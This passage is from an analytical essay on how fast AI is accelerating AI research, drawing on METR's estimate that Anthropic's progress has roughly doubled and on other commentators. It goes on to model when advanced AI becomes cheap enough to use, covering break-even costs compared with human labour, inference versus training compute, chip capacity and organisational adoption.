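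METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is more direct evidence. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

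Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. That progress comes from both better methods and growth in training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, so if σ is 1 and the two matter equally, research labour has to rise ninefold, the square of three. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten.

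Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which is close, but people are poor judges of such gains. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written soon after Mythos Preview appeared, that METR had earlier found software engineers greatly overestimating how much AI helped them. At the time, Anthropic's researchers put their gain at fourfold, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6-fold. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain in labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

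If labour and compute were strong complements, even unlimited AI labour could not have tripled the rate at which Anthropic improved its methods unless the company also had more compute for experiments, which it probably did. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Progress is four times as fast if both inputs rise fourfold, but only 2.1 times as fast if labour alone does.

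Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Tadepalli's objection is about compute for experiments rather than training compute. METR may have examined that too, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how well it answers the objection.

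By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

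Seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). In the article, the term means AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than self-sustaining acceleration. AI could have helped a great deal with individual steps without changing the overall trend by October. The interview is also weaker evidence than the October report, which compared the claim with measurements.

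None of these laboratories had a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's compute bill was growing about fivefold a year while its research accelerated, which fits Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 2026 evidence shows that AI can speed up research when laboratories are also getting more chips. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if investors stopped paying for more.

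### The value of chips and the date of superintelligence

If experiments are the bottleneck, abundant AI researchers make chips more valuable for research. In the formula above, with σ at 0.5, 10% more compute raises research effort by 4.8% with the original amount of labour and by 9.9% with a hundred times as much, because progress then depends almost entirely on how many ideas the laboratory can test. Losing access to new chips would then slow research greatly, and a collapse in investment would delay superintelligence by about as much as the compute-based forecasts in the previous section imply, or more.

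If AI systems that do research can substitute for experiments, chips are valuable because they run those systems. Todd expects the price of compute to move towards the value of the work an AI can do with it. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip cost about $2 an hour in early 2026, and Todd suggests that a human-level AI worker could push the price towards a typical American white-collar wage of about $50 an hour. Data centres would then look like a bargain, provided someone could earn money from the research before competitors copied it.

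The two cases lead to very different dates once investment stops. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that r is 1.25. If AI researchers can do without extra experiments, efficiency rises 16-fold in about 20 months. If the shortage of chips keeps research effort at its present level, the same four doublings take 6, 10, 18 and 32 months, or five and a half years in total. A laboratory could reduce the shortage by moving chips from customers to research, but Anthropic already uses most of its compute for research, so it could do this only once and would lose revenue.

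The effect of a stop in funding also depends on when it happens. While people still do most of the research, it would slow the hiring of researchers and the growth of experiments. Once AI can do nearly all of the research, the chips already in data centres might be enough for it to continue, if r is well above 1 and small experiments are informative.

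## When advanced systems become cheap enough to use

A forecast that an AI system will "arrive" in 2028 could refer to any of four dates. Greater efficiency brings all of them forward, but in different ways:

| Date | What is true from then on | How efficiency brings it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Some system can do the task, at any price | A given training budget produces a stronger model |
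| Break-even | A system does the task for less than a person charges | Each attempt costs less to run |
| Capacity | The world has enough chips to do the task wherever customers want it | Each chip completes more tasks |
| Proliferation | Many organisations can build such a system themselves | Matching an existing model takes less training compute |

Most published forecasts give the date when AI will first be able to do a task, whatever the cost. METR's time horizons also measure capability this way, because METR lets a model keep working until more tokens no longer help. It can be much longer before AI does the task as cheaply as a person. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord said in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a person would solve one puzzle for less than $5. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved it, but the computation cost far more.

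### How long break-even takes

Suppose a new system can do a task for $10,000 in inference, and a person charges $1,000. The wait until AI is as cheap as the person is

log(AI cost / human cost) / log(yearly fall in AI cost)

If the cost falls tenfold a year, AI breaks even after one year. If it falls threefold, break-even takes about two.

This assumes that every attempt succeeds and nobody has to check the result. Suppose instead that half the attempts succeed and a person spends $300 worth of time checking each one. A success then costs twice the sum of the inference and the check, so inference has to fall to $200, a fiftyfold drop, before AI breaks even:

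| Yearly fall in cost | Years to break-even, inference only | Years to break-even, with checking and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 27-fold | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 73-fold | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If each check cost $500 or more, even free inference would not make AI cheaper than the person unless the model also became more reliable.

The last two rates come from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which estimates how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has fallen. The median across score levels is 73-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to precise estimates is about 32,000-fold a year, but the very expensive o1 distorts it. Excluding the score level that o1 affects lowers the average to 27-fold. The cost of long agent tasks may fall at a different rate.

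A cut in training budgets can delay an advanced system's arrival by much more than it delays break-even. In the earlier 1,000-fold example, a halt in the growth of training compute delayed the system by about 20 months. Chips and the software that runs models would keep improving during that time. Suppose these improvements cut the cost of running any model threefold a year, and the cost falls tenfold a year once developers have a working system to distil. The delayed system would then cost about $1,550 per task when it appeared and break even about two months later, which is only 11 months later than it would have without the halt.

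### What agents cost compared with people

In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked what an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. METR's total spending on its tests could not answer this, because METR often keeps a model running long after its results have stopped improving. Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget per task, and divided the budget by the horizon:

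| | Hourly cost at a favourable task length | Hourly cost near the model's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $13 | $120 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $120 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, in which case practical use would fall further behind METR's trend. However, the chart covered only a few models. METR had also estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, so Ord thought the costs shown for those two models might be several times too high.

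A more serious problem is that the chart's budget is the most a model may spend on any one task, far more than it typically spends. A model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. The budget therefore has to cover four-hour tasks, but Ord divides it by a horizon of one or two hours.

METR's records of individual runs give much lower costs. At OpenRouter's prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29. Across successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near the model's time horizon have cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, with no upward trend. These figures somewhat understate the cost of using the models, because successful runs tend to be cheaper and a program checks the answers for free. But even if half the attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the cost per success rises only to about 6% of what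 a person would charge.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* also gives evidence against a steep rise in hourly costs. AISI compared the time tasks take people with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete them, using its own cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so tokens per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer. The hourly cost rises only if newer models cost more per token.

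The comparison is similar for larger projects. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. That many tokens would cost $300 at $10 per million, roughly the price of Fable 5 in mid-2026, while the expert would cost $2,400 at Ord's hourly rate. In MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At the same price, a billion tokens cost $10,000, not much less than the $14,400 an engineer would charge for three weeks.

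Agents do worse on problems that people have already worked on intensively. METR (2026) measured what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than an agent. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

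The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports gains of about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The longest expenditure horizon was $3,300, far less than the estimated $250,000 of human work already in the project. METR suggests that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, so running one for twice as long does not double the gain. METR did not test Fable 5, Opus 5, or people working with agents.

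Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most of these runs. If they are 80% of the cost, a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the total by only 18%. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but research with expensive experiments would still break even later than token prices alone imply.

Models cannot yet do some work at any price. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

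### Whether larger models are more economical

A larger model costs more per token, but it could still be cheaper per task if it needed fewer tokens. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this on five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, worked out whether a string contained an even number of ones, and looked up items in a list. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially with the length of the problem, *n*. Leaving out lucky guesses, it was about

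e^(−n/ν)

where ν measures capability. For addition, ν was 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and doubling the number of parameters raised it about 1.6-fold. But the larger models' correct answers were generally no shorter.

The largest model has 47 times as many parameters as the smallest, so an answer of the same length takes about 47 times as much computation. Suppose the model tries again until a program confirms that its answer is correct, and the checking itself takes no computation. On these figures, the smallest model uses less computation in total for lists of up to about 110 numbers. For a list of 200, it fails so often that it uses 24 times as much as the largest. A larger model can therefore do harder problems, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed for easy ones.

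The tasks were simple, and all five models had learned from the same teacher, which may be why their answers were similar in length. Still, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about successive generations of leading models, attributing their gains mainly to completing more kinds of task more reliably and less to efficiency (quoted in METR's 2026 review of capability measures).

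Once a small model can do a task, a company may not need a data centre for it. *Intelligence per Watt*, the study that Jefferies cited, found that small models are quickly catching up with large ones. 华尔街见闻 reports that banks and other firms with sensitive data already want to run models on their own machines. If costs are falling tenfold a year, a small model's 50–85% saving in energy and compute lets a task break even four to ten months sooner, but only if the model can do the task.

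### Paying at inference instead of in training

A developer can often improve a model's results without more training by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Ruiloba Portilla estimated how much extra inference makes up for a smaller training run. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens, while models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla's general rule is less favourable, with about 25 times as much inference needed to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

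Suppose a $1 billion training run would produce a model that does the $1,000 task for $400. By the 25-fold rule, a $100 million run could produce one that does it for $10,000. A developer who cannot raise $1 billion can still have a capable model by the capability date, but if costs fall tenfold a year, that model will break even a year later than the larger run's would have. The smaller run is still cheaper overall for fewer than about 94,000 tasks, because it saves $900 million in training and costs an extra $9,600 per task.

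Some customers would pay more for an AI agent than for a person doing the same work. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, and that speed may be worth the extra money when the work is urgent.

Inference can replace training only up to a point. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores eventually stop rising as models use more tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. The benefit of extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using software tools to help customers.

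Extra inference helps most where a model can check its own work. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' time horizon at 80% reliability, measured in human working time, from about 2 hours to 14. If the models used their full budgets, they used 20 times the tokens for seven times the horizon, so the token cost per hour of horizon nearly tripled. On a medical test, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference.

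A developer can also pay for long reasoning once, instead of each time someone uses the model. An expensive system writes worked solutions to hard problems, and the developer trains the next model to produce such answers directly. This would shorten the time between when a capability first appears and when using it breaks even. Ruiloba Portilla finds that inference has become cheap enough to make the method practical, but outsiders cannot see how much laboratories already repeat the cycle.

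Using more inference in place of training also lets advanced abilities spread sooner. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a training run becomes ten times cheaper in about 15 months. An organisation could skip that wait by paying 25 times as much for inference on each task. It would still need enough chips to run the model, so it might only be able to use the ability for a few valuable tasks.

### Having enough chips

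Suppose customers want AI to do 100 million tasks a year, but the available chips can do only one million. If each year the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold and better methods triple the number of tasks each chip can do, capacity grows 7.5-fold a year and meets demand in 2.3 years. If companies stop adding chips but methods keep improving at the same rate, it takes 4.2 years.

While chips are scarce, their owners can charge whatever the highest bidder will pay. If a task costs $50 to run on an AI model but a person charges $1,000 for it, the model's price could stay close to $1,000 until there are enough chips to meet demand. Efficiency gains would then raise chip owners' profits before they lowered prices for users.

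A fall in training spending could ease this shortage. Serving customers probably took less than a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. If a laboratory in that position gave up research and training, it could at least triple the compute available to customers without buying more chips. Its next model would come later or not at all, but many more people could use its existing models. If investors also stopped paying for data centres, the extra capacity would be a one-time gain, and the capacity date for more demanding systems could slip by years.

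### Adoption outside and inside the laboratory

A cheap and plentiful system changes little until organisations change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how soon AI has its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on easily checked work and on open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on open-ended tasks were no surprise.

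If they are right, moving the break-even date by a year matters much less than it seems. Suppose a hospital needs five years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. If it begins as soon as AI is cheap enough, a one-year delay in break-even means it finishes in six years instead of five. If it begins earlier, the delay may make no difference.

AI research is the most important exception, because a laboratory can adopt its own systems. It already has the chips, its staff know the models well, and it does not have to persuade a customer. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers this strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. A doubling without an obvious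 shortage of compute rules out the strictest views of how much compute limits research, but Davidson thinks compute could still become a limit later.

A laboratory may not need to wait for break-even either. If being a month ahead of its rivals is worth $400 million, as in the earlier example, it could pay $10,000 each for 1,000 research tasks that people would do for $1,000 each. The extra $9 million would be less than the value of a single day's lead. The capability date would matter most to that laboratory, and it would need only enough chips for its own research, not for the whole economy.

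Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They point to models' weakness at open-ended work, which also affects AI laboratories, since choosing a research direction is open-ended and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that AI designed useful. If models overcome this weakness, a few laboratories could have very capable research systems years before most hospitals or law firms change how they work.
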